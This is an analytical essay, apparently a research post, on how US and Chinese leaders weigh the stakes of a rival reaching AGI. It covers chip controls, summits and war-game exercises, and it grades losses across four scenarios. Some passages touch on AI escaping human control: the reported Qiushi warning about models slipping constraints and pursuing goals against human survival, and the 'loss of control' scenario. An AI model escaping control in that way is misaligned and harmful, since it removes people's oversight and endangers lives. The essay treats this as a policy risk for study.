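An interested party can still be right, and Transformer's account has limits. Its strongest evidence against a race is that Beijing's AI Plus program doesn't mention AGI and that the Chinese government hasn't gathered its computing power into one project. This suggests that China has no crash program for AGI, but a Chinese company could build AGI without one. Other critics question what the winner would gain. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology, and Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing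 the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that the first to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

Politicians have absorbed the message, which matters for estimating a president's stake. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that pausing AI development could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." People in China have heard the message too. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's talk of global dominance made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

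### The political cost of losing

A president who has called AI a race that America must win would find it hard to explain losing. Even with the United States still ahead, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in November 2026 of failing to protect the country's technological edge. She wrote that America can't keep its lead if the department "fails to enforce its own controls" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026).

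Political opponents blamed earlier presidents for similar failures, some of them imaginary. After the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, Republicans accused Harry Truman's administration of having "lost China," although the United States had never controlled it. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Democrats accused Dwight Eisenhower of complacency. Kennedy then campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to have more missiles. Fear of blame can therefore give a president a personal reason to act even in Case A, where the country would lose little.

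The penalty is limited, however. Eisenhower couldn't run again, and his party lost the White House in 1960 but won it back in 1968. A second-term president today would risk damage to his reputation and defeat for his party. Voters would likely also blame him if he started a war they thought unnecessary.

### Britain's loss of preeminence

Countries usually want to be ahead for the sake of something else, such as safety, wealth or self-government. If they can have these without being first, losing first place is not a disaster. The American economy, for example, overtook Britain's in the late 19th century, and by the end of the Second World War the United States was far stronger in almost every respect. Britain lost its empire and much of its influence, but nobody conquered it, and its people are now about five times richer than they were in 1900.

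The usual reply is that Britain was lucky to be succeeded by the United States, which went on to defend it through NATO and sell it missiles for its nuclear submarines. But even the United States sometimes humiliated Britain. In 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, Washington used Britain's need for American financial support to force it to withdraw. An unfriendly leading power could have demanded much more.

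Britain also had a less friendly rival in Germany. Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes in the Americas, but it built battleships to stay ahead of Germany and fought two world wars against it. British leaders evidently cared less about being first than about which country would replace Britain and what that country might do. Americans who fear China see it as more like Germany in that period than like the United States.

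Two differences should make Americans less afraid of China than the British were of Germany. China is an ocean away, while Germany was just across the North Sea from Britain, and in Case B the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent. But Britain could rely on protection from the United States, the country that had overtaken it. If China overtook the United States, Americans would have no stronger ally, and would have to rely on their own weapons, their distance from China and whatever allies they had kept.

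## Checking claimed stakes against what each government does

Leaders can call AI decisive for their country's future without giving anything up for it. If they believed that a rival's AGI would end their rule or their country's independence, they should be willing to make large sacrifices to prevent it. China's leaders showed this kind of willingness when they kept their nuclear program going through the famine of 1959 to 1961. The foreign minister of the time said China would build advanced weapons even if people had to pawn their trousers.

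A government that feared a rival's AGI this much could do several things:

| What a frightened government would do | What would suggest it isn't so frightened |
|---|---|
| Cut off the rival's chips or raw materials, even at a high price in trade | Selling them for revenue or trading them for lower tariffs |
| Spend on its own AI as if at war | Funding AI like any other promising industry |
| Offer to limit its own AI if the rival accepts the same limits | Holding talks that leave development alone |
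| Prepare to sabotage the rival's project, and warn the rival | Hard to say, because most preparations would be secret |

This test is more informative about China than about the United States. A president who expects American companies to win might consider a Chinese AGI catastrophic and still do little about it, because he doesn't think it will happen. China is behind, so its leaders have more reason to worry that the United States will build AGI first.

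### American chip controls

Export controls are the costliest step Washington has openly taken to slow Chinese AI. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules over the next two years. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* interprets the controls as half of a strategy to reach AGI first; the other half is investing in computing power at home and among partners. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had government agencies work through how an AI arms race with China might go in a 2022 exercise that included trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

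The chip export controls haven't cost the United States much. Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, less than 0.1% of American GDP. The risk of provoking China may matter more than the lost sales. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

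President Trump has gone back and forth on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025, his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and allowed them again in July. In December he announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, a decision Sullivan called "nuts." The US government would receive 25 percent of the revenue.

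Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision to allow H200 chip sales to China. It argues that critics' fears made sense only if superintelligence was close, that AI progress had leveled off, and that strict controls would needlessly exclude American suppliers from the world's largest chip market. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so the claim about a plateau is out of date. But the paper is right that the decision depends on how close superintelligence is. A government that expected a Chinese AGI to end American self-government within a few years would not let China buy the chips to build it in exchange for a share of the revenue. It might allow the sales if it thought AGI was far away, or if it believed, as some of Trump's officials did, that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

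Washington has since restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, which had given them access without importing the chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

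Chinese scholars tend to see more continuity in American policy than Americans do. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues that the last three administrations differed in emphasis but all treated China as their most important strategic competitor in AI. She is probably right about that. But a strategic competitor is not necessarily a threat to survival, and Washington has adjusted its export controls as if it were weighing them against sales and trade talks.

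### Trump on guardrails and superintelligence

Trump talks about AI as a contest with very high stakes. On a trip to Ireland in September 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins." The day before, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed. Trump conceded that some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces," according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

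Two weeks later Trump compared fears that AI could kill everyone to what he considers hoaxes, such as climate change. He refused to put "brakes" on AI because the United States was "leading China by a lot," and gave the same reason for not working with China on it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). These remarks show that he wants to keep the lead, but he doesn't say in them what he thinks would happen if the United States lost it. He also doesn't seem very worried about losing it soon.

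On September 29 he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. The new name makes his statements harder to interpret, because he may mean chatbots when he says superintelligence. The same day, the White House announced a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)).

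However, the administration hasn't always put speed first. In CFR's *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute*, a speaker recalls that as late as March 2026 the administration would have thought it "nuts" to suppress an American model for safety, but that it then tried to hold one back. A president who feared a Chinese lead above all would be reluctant to do this, so the administration evidently also worried about the danger from the American model itself.

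### How Beijing has responded to the controls

After Washington allowed sales of American H20 chips to China again in 2025, Beijing declined to buy them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, presents this as one sign that people in Chinese AI are less focused than Americans on when AGI will arrive. Beijing also had other motives, including suspicion that the chips weren't secure and a wish to give Huawei more customers. But these are long-term concerns, and a government that expected an American AGI within a year or two and feared for its own survival would want every useful chip immediately.

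Articles in official Chinese journals recommend patience. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister publication of *Qiushi*, that China still depends on others for the best training chips and that its basic research is too weak. He hopes outside pressure will push Chinese engineers to find cheaper methods than the American approach of using more and more chips and electricity. He also insists that AI is a tool, not a new kind of mind, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes.

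Beijing also has a powerful way to hurt American technology companies. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic components. In October 2025, it announced export rules that would have let it review each shipment of rare earths for making advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, it suspended the rules for a year as part of a deal that included lower American tariffs. Trump did much the same with the H200, in that each government used its ability to slow the other's AI to bargain over trade.

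China's spending is large, but it isn't on a wartime scale. The national chip fund that Beijing set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) to invest over several years, which is less than a fifth of China's official defense spending for one year. Local governments and companies spend a lot more, but Xi has questioned some of it. In July 2025, he asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC elites voice AI-skepticism*. He sounds worried about waste, but his question could also be the first step toward concentrating resources in a few strong projects, which *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to do. By that paper's estimate, the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China could still match the largest American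 training runs of the time if it put enough of its chips in one place.

Beijing may be starting to treat its best models as strategic assets. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to them, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts. Such limits would hurt China abroad, where it has been winning users with free and open models.

### The charge of fearmongering

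In September, Amodei proposed that American companies slow down, which a Chinese leader terrified of American AGI should have liked. But Amodei also called on Washington to keep looking for ways to limit Chinese AI. China's Foreign Ministry called his warnings about China confrontational and "fearmongering," and said all parties should work together (ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026)).

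This is only weak evidence that Beijing isn't afraid. From China's point of view, an American slowdown combined with tighter limits on China could leave the American lead intact, so even a frightened government might have rejected the package. Beijing also didn't publicly propose the half that would have appealed to it, a slowdown by both countries, and that is stronger evidence. In making its charge, the ministry didn't dismiss AI risk in general. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his own warnings the same month, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Associated Press that China is paying more attention to loss of control, malicious use and cyber threats.

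### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

The most alarming recent statement in the Party's own press appeared in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026, in an article on the global governance of AI by Qing Yuan, which is probably a pen name. He describes how AI's dangers cross borders, citing deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. He then writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

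The idea wasn't new to the Chinese press. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first, though the newspaper added that his views weren't necessarily its own. In July, a *Qiushi* commentator explained Xi's wish for AI to run "both fast and steady." The commentator listed biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a widening gap between countries as risks, but did not include human extinction.

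Analysts disagree about how official Qing's warning is. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* as a looser "intelligence burst," which need not mean AI that improves itself faster and faster.

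Qing builds much of his article around Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July, but he doesn't attribute the sentence about human survival to Xi. *Qiushi* publishes other commentaries on AI under pen names, including a July piece by Wen Ping titled, in translation, "Let technology always remain a human tool." Senior editors most likely consider the warning acceptable for officials to read and repeat. The same words from Xi or a Politburo document would be stronger evidence of the leadership's view.

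Even if Xi agrees with every word, the article is about loss of control (Case D), which would endanger Americans as much as Chinese. Qing criticizes "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, but he doesn't suggest that the United States would use AGI to overthrow the Party. He wants international cooperation, and as jacquesthibs points out, he doesn't call for slowing down.

Chinese companies haven't slowed down either. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "a very plain idea." If Beijing seriously expected self-improving AI to threaten human survival, it could stop Chinese companies more easily than any others.

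### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became more prominent each time. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

On September 20, before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. On the day of the Trump-Xi meeting, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Ghobrial (2026), in *AI arms race takes centre stage*).

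Two days later, the governments agreed to establish a formal AI dialogue, with the next session planned for November. That same day, Trump said he would rather not work with China on the technology. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded politely to his use of "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Afterward Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails," and Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. If Bessent's account is accurate, this goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and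 adds little, so the details come mainly from the American side.

Trump's tone changed a great deal between September and November, but the agreements still commit neither country to much. A dialogue and a notification system would leave both free to build whatever they like, and it isn't clear what the guardrails would limit. In September, Sun expected the most useful topics to be cyberattacks, biological misuse, major failures and loss of human control. All of these can harm both countries, and discussing them doesn't require either leader to say what he would do if the other's AGI worked as intended.

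Disputes about other matters also hinder talks on AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that the AI talks were subject to the ups and downs of the wider relationship. If both governments saw their survival at stake, they would have good reason to keep talking about AI even when they were at odds over trade.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercises

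Neither government has had to respond to a rival on the verge of AGI, so exercises are the closest substitute for a real case. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

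In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. This imaginary program is more than four times as large as China's real chip fund, which Beijing will spend over a much longer period. In the second turn, a leading American company asks the government for support because it has passed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

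Participants first had to decide whether to believe these technical claims. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants disagreed about how a Chinese AGI would put American security at risk. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. How large and lasting they thought the advantage would be also affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasized safety would have given up some of the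 American lead in return for an understanding with China.

The exercises suggest that people with the same intelligence reports can make very different choices because they disagree about what AGI does. To predict how a president would respond to news of a Chinese moonshot, one would also have to know whether he thought it would lead to Case A, a short Chinese lead, or to Case C, a decisive strategic advantage. But participants in a game don't lose elections or start real wars, so some may have been bolder than they would be in office. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often real officials would choose each option, and they provide no direct evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to an American AGI.

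### Stokes's advice to plan an intervention

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report advises U.S. officials to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project. At an online event, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers.

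Stokes, a former White House official, was speaking for himself. His proposal is evidence that serious people in Washington now consider such attacks worth studying, but not that the government is prepared to carry them out. If anything, it suggests that he thinks the planning hasn't gone far enough, although secret plans could exist without his knowledge. He also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with China, so he doesn't see force as a substitute for diplomacy.

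Governments often plan for wars they don't expect to fight, so a study of possible strikes on Chinese data centers would be weaker evidence of an American president's fears than a decision to move intelligence satellites, missiles or large sums of money. A specific warning from Beijing against such strikes could be more informative than the study, because it would suggest that China took the threat seriously and valued the data centers highly.

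### Three readings of the record

Neither government acts as if it expects a rival's AGI to destroy it soon. Their leaders may not see the stakes as existential. That would fit with both governments' bargaining over chips and rare earths, Trump officials' definition of winning by market share, and Beijing's interest in spreading AI through the economy, whether or not it is also pursuing AGI. But leaders who thought AGI could be catastrophic in 20 years could also behave this way.

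Another possibility is that leaders don't yet believe AGI is near. The timing of Washington's actions in 2026 supports this explanation. As models improved, the administration tried to hold one back, closed off remote access to chips and became more interested in guardrails. jacquesthibs has the impression that AI companies in China are taking AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If Xi thinks the same way, he might expect an American AGI to be a very good workforce and see no reason to risk a war over it.

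Leaders might also be hiding their fear. China's leaders have the stronger motive, because admitting that an American AGI could bring down the Party would reveal a weakness to foreign rivals and to people at home. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China will try to conceal its weaknesses and its strengths, for instance by passing off the electricity use of large computing clusters as that of aluminum smelters. It estimates that the United States might discover major Chinese advances one or two years late.

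A government can hide its fear more easily than the actions that fear would lead it to take. Beijing could keep an AGI project secret, but secrecy doesn't explain why it turned down useful chips in 2025 or gave up pressure on rare earths. Secrecy also wouldn't work if China wanted to deter an American project, because a threat can't deter Washington unless Washington knows about it. Disbelief that AGI is near probably explains more of the record than concealment does, but it is hard to distinguish from the view that the stake isn't existential.

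The explanations differ in what they predict as AGI gets closer:

| If leaders... | Then as AGI gets closer... |
|---|---|
| don't see the stake as existential | they keep trading chips and minerals for other benefits, even after saying that AGI is near |
| don't yet believe AGI is near | a convincing breakthrough by the rival brings a sudden rise in spending, stricter controls and serious offers to limit both sides |
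| are hiding their fear | spies, satellites or leaks reveal preparations that don't match what they say in public |

The timing of any policy change would be especially useful evidence. If Beijing stopped trading its rare earth controls for tariff cuts soon after an American company demonstrated AGI, its earlier restraint probably came from doubts about how close AGI was. If it kept bargaining as before, Chinese leaders probably didn't think the Party's survival depended on the outcome. But they might also have kept bargaining because they saw no way to stop the Americans without unacceptable losses, so evidence about their military and intelligence options would matter too.

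Internal documents would be the best evidence, but they may not become public in time to help. The public learned only decades later, from declassified papers, how seriously John F. Kennedy's officials had considered attacking China's nuclear program.

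## Deciding which losses are existential

People call many kinds of loss "existential," from human extinction to falling behind permanently. The word is more useful if it covers only irreversible losses that end a leader's rule, a regime, a state or a population. Most of what Chinese and American leaders stand to lose does not meet that definition, so grading their losses requires a scale with several levels.

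### Nuechterlein's scale

In *National interests and foreign policy*, the political scientist Donald Nuechterlein (1976) proposed a scale that researchers still use. He divides a country's interests into defense, the economy, world order and ideology, and grades how much is at stake in each.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Survival | An immediate threat could destroy the country or its form of government |
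| Vital | The harm would be so severe that leaders will compromise only up to a point, and may fight |
| Major | The harm would be painful, but leaders can usually settle the matter by negotiating |
| Peripheral | The country as a whole would hardly notice |

Nuechterlein suggests reserving the top grade, survival, for urgent, believable threats that could destroy both a country and its system of government. No economic, world-order or ideological issue can meet that standard by itself, so under it losing primacy can't be a survival loss, however damaging it is.

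Party rule can qualify because it is China's form of government, but it doesn't fit neatly on Nuechterlein's scale. Ćurčić, Dragišić and Dabetić point out in *Matrix Adaptation for Modern Challenges* that he designed the scale for relations between states and left little room for a country's internal stability, which they add as a separate category. An American AGI might bring down the Party by turning Chinese people against it, without anything Nuechterlein would count as an attack. The three researchers also warn that analysts can disagree on grades because grading is partly a matter of judgment.

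The Commission on America's National Interests, a bipartisan group of politicians, former officials and scholars, used a similar scale, with the grades vital, extremely important, important and secondary. According to *America's National Interests*, an "extremely important" loss would harm the United States but not imperil it.

The Commission on America's National Interests (1996) named only five vital interests:

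1. preventing nuclear, biological and chemical attacks on the United States
2. preventing a hostile power from dominating Europe or Asia
3. keeping hostile major powers away from American borders and from control of the seas
4. preventing the collapse of global systems such as trade and energy
5. ensuring that American allies survive

The Belfer Center's *What are America's National Interests?* reports that by 2000 the list of vital interests no longer included preventing the domination of Europe or Asia, but did include productive relations with China and Russia. Within four years, a similar group of experts had changed its mind about what was vital. The Commission's top grade also covers both dangers that could destroy the country and dangers that would make it much poorer, so Nuechterlein's separate grade for survival is more useful here.

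### Whose existence, and for how long

The scale measures how bad a loss is. To decide whether the loss is existential, it also helps to ask whose existence is at stake, whether anyone could reverse the loss, and whether there is time to adapt before it is complete.

The fall of the Soviet Communist Party was existential for the regime. After hard-liners failed to seize power in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin suspended the party's activities in Russia within days and banned it in November. The party had ruled for more than 70 years, but it had less than three months to adapt and never regained power. Britain also never regained its place as the leading world power, but its system of government survived and its leaders had decades to adjust.

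Time matters most in Case B, where the rival has a lasting lead but nuclear deterrence still works. A country that is losing slowly can copy the leader's technology, look for new allies or change its policies. None of these is guaranteed to work, and a country loses all three options once it can no longer resist.

### Grades for the four cases

The grades below are judgments of how much is at stake in each case, not how likely the case is. The Case D grades assume that the AI permanently escapes human control and does serious harm in both countries.

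| What is at stake | A. Short lead | B. Lasting lead | C. Decisive strategic advantage | D. Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party rule | Peripheral | Vital | **Survival** | **Survival** |
| China's growth and public order | Peripheral | Major | Vital | Vital |
| National rejuvenation | Peripheral | Major | Vital | Major |
| US survival and self-government | Peripheral | Major | **Survival** | **Survival** |
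| US primacy | Peripheral | Vital | Vital | Peripheral |
| US alliances | Peripheral | Major | Vital | Peripheral |
| US technological lead | Major | Major | Vital | Peripheral |

The most debatable grade is "vital" for Party rule in Case B. It seems right because a foreign lead would probably take years to turn people against the Party, so leaders would have many chances to keep the danger from becoming existential. A Chinese leader who shares Xi's view of the Soviet collapse might still choose "survival," because the Party could lose power without losing a war.

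American self-government gets a lower grade in Case B because the United States could still retaliate against an attack, and voters could later replace a government that Chinese propaganda had helped elect.

Primacy is harder to grade. Posen would probably call losing it a major loss unless China came to dominate Europe and Asia, while Brooks and his colleagues would be more worried. The table takes the more worried view, partly because most American leaders have shared it. Primacy stays at "vital" even in Case C because Americans could lose first place and still govern themselves. The table grades the loss of self-government in a separate row.

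A short Chinese lead would do little damage to the United States as a whole, but the technological lead still counts as a "major" loss in Case A because losing it could cause a stock market shock and a political scandal. A short American lead would cause Xi some embarrassment, but China is already behind, so the news would surprise fewer people.

Losses of rank get low grades in Case D because the rival wouldn't take anyone's place, and danger to life matters far more. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who lost control of a rapidly improving AI couldn't return to a safer arrangement. They compare officials who would accept this danger to people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

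The table has no row for China's survival as a state because Chinese leaders' fears center on the Party. But in Cases C and D, China's independence would be in as much danger as America's. Leaving this out would make China's losses look like a problem only for its rulers.

### The case that only the Party could fall

According to one view, an American AGI could end Party rule, while the United States would lose only its rank to a Chinese AGI. Panickssery comes close to this view. He thinks some Americans really fear that AI would let the Party defend itself, since an American victory might let Washington overthrow the Party.

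Chinese leaders have some historical reason for concern. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as challenging its core interests. Panickssery quotes Henry Kissinger's contrast between a "missionary" American exceptionalism and a Chinese one that doesn't try to convert other countries. On this account, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to use a decisive advantage to change its rival's government.

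Even if that is true, it only shows a difference in how likely the winner is to use its power, not that Americans could protect themselves if Beijing did. In Case C they would depend on the goodwill of China's leaders, as Chinese leaders would depend on the goodwill of Americans.

The view is more convincing in Case B, the only case in which Party rule gets a higher grade than American self-government. Unlike American parties, the Party has no routine way to lose power and come back. But the gap is only one grade, and losing primacy would be a vital loss for Americans, so the difference can't support the claim that only one of the two countries faces an existential danger.

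### The case that dominance threatens everyone

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that a country with a strategic monopoly would leave its rivals' fate "subject to its will." They compare sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Delaney focuses on Chinese fears of American superintelligence, but says the same logic applies to any pair of rivals. He thinks Russia might have even more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete.

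This is right about Case C, but it leaves open whether a rival's AGI would lead there. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon, since governments can disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) expresses similar doubts about decisive advantages, and defines "trampling" as using such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. It argues that an adversary might doubt that the advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it for trampling.

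The last of these doubts is the least reassuring because, as Patell and Guest explain, a country's intentions can change when its leaders are replaced or gain more power. A Chinese leader might believe that the current US president doesn't want to overthrow the Party but still worry about the next one. Americans would have the same worry about Xi and his successors.

A temporary lead in AGI can do permanent damage. An adversary might expect to catch up eventually, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1949, after four years. But if the United States used two years of dominance to remove the Party from power, the loss would be existential for the regime, because China could later build an equally good AI without bringing the Party back.

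The strongest form of MAIM's premise holds only if a rival's project is likely to lead to Case C or D. In Case B, both superpowers would have serious reasons for alarm, but neither's survival would be immediately at stake. Anyone who argues from superintelligence to attacks on any promising AGI project overlooks this difference.

### The case that the incumbent has more to lose

A third view is that the United States has more at stake because it already has a primacy to lose and China does not. The Commission on America's National Interests (2000) gives some support to this view. Its members were convinced that without American global leadership, Americans' fortunes, values and even lives would be in danger.

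People often mind losing something more than they would have minded never having it. An American president might therefore accept more risk to keep first place than a Chinese leader would accept to gain it.

But the Commission left primacy off both its lists of vital interests. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing U.S. Vital National Security Interests* (2026) also omits it, listing defense of the homeland, success in a major war, and freedom of movement by sea and air. American leadership may help protect all of these interests, but its value then depends on how well the country could protect them without it.

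The argument also leaves out the power that China's leaders already hold at home, where the Party has ruled since 1949. Many of them see national rejuvenation as recovering a position that foreigners took from China in the 19th century, so failing to get it back could also feel like a loss.

The incumbent's disadvantage is clearest in Cases A and B, where the United States could lose a lead that China never had. But rank is only one of the things at risk, and which country used to be first matters much less once a rival can overthrow governments at will.

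### The mistake of comparing different cases

The most common mistake in comparing these stakes is to imagine Case C for one country and Case B for the other. For example, someone who says that an American AGI could topple the Party while a Chinese AGI would only end American primacy is imagining a far more powerful American system than Chinese one.

American hawks can make the same mistake in reverse. Panickssery quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," which is plausible only if the AGI leads to something like Case C. Americans who accept this claim but assume their own AGI would merely leave China a few years behind will see Chinese fears as paranoia. But China's leaders have good reason to fear for their rule if American AGI would give Washington a decisive advantage.

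Delaney defines China's near-total disempowerment as either the end of Party rule or the loss of China's great-power status. The first would be existential for the regime, but the second could happen with the Party still firmly in charge. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. This figure covers both outcomes, so using it as the probability that Beijing expects the Party to fall would probably overestimate Chinese leaders' fear.

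A fair comparison considers both countries in the same case and the same kind of victim in each. In Case C, both regimes could fall. In Case B, both countries could lose rank, and the Party might also face a slower threat to its rule.

### The end of the Party and the end of China

If the Party fell, China would probably still exist, with its people, territory and nuclear weapons, though a new government might struggle to control all of them. Officials say the Party's security and the people's are inseparable, but the Party has an obvious interest in that claim.

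The end of the Party might not bring democracy either. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes and found that about half of regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. Many Chinese citizens could end up with different officials running a similar system.

The loss could also be much worse. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia kept its nuclear weapons and took over the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council, but its economy shrank drastically and men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. In China, the fall of the last imperial dynasty in 1912 led to years of rule by warlords.

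Chinese citizens therefore have good reasons to fear a sudden collapse, even if they dislike the Party. But they would have less reason than its leaders to risk a nuclear war to prevent one. Most citizens could survive the end of the Party's rule, while a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of them. This difference matters because China's leaders would decide whether to take that risk, without a vote by citizens.

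A similar distinction applies to Americans in Case C. A victorious China could abolish their form of government without killing them. Many might still think self-government is worth a great risk, but that would be a judgment about how they want to live. Only Case D, or a war, directly threatens the population's survival.

### What happens to leaders who lose power

Leaders may care about their own fate as well as their country's. An American president has to leave office after two terms at most, whatever happens with AI, and usually retires to write memoirs and give speeches. That kind of retirement isn't guaranteed. Prosecutors brought four criminal cases against Donald Trump after his first term, though he was free to run again and won.

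Leaving office can be much more dangerous where there is no accepted way to do it. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that about 8 percent of leaders who left office by their country's normal procedures then suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those whose opponents removed them by other means, such as a coup. Coup leaders have a strong reason to punish a predecessor who might try to return.

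In earlier work, Goemans used this danger to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realizing they were losing. They feared what would happen to them after defeat, and continuing the war gave them at least some chance of avoiding it.

Later findings are less bleak for autocrats. *Accountable for what?* finds that 47 percent of the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 suffered jail, death or exile on leaving office, and that the type of regime largely determined their fate. Leaders of party regimes often retire safely if the party stays in power. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao did so in China, but Zhao Ziyang, whom the Party removed in 1989 for opposing the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests, spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

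These figures also include exile as a punishment, which it often isn't. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) describes a "golden parachute" for leaders such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda, who went to a villa in Saudi Arabia. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa 2025) found that most exiled leaders eventually returned home and resumed power. But exile has become less dependable. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003 and was in an international court's custody three years later.

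Leaders can fare better after losing power if they have time to negotiate. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) found that dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if a constitution they had made stayed in force after a transition to democracy. A sudden collapse leaves no time to negotiate. In 1989, Romanian soldiers shot Nicolae Ceaușescu three days after he fled his headquarters, while Poland's communist leaders negotiated their way out of power and stayed in politics.

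Xi could therefore lose far more than an American president if a rival's AGI brought down his government. He might also lose power while the Party stayed in charge, if other senior officials blamed him for falling behind. He is 73, so he may worry less about losses that would take 20 years to arrive.

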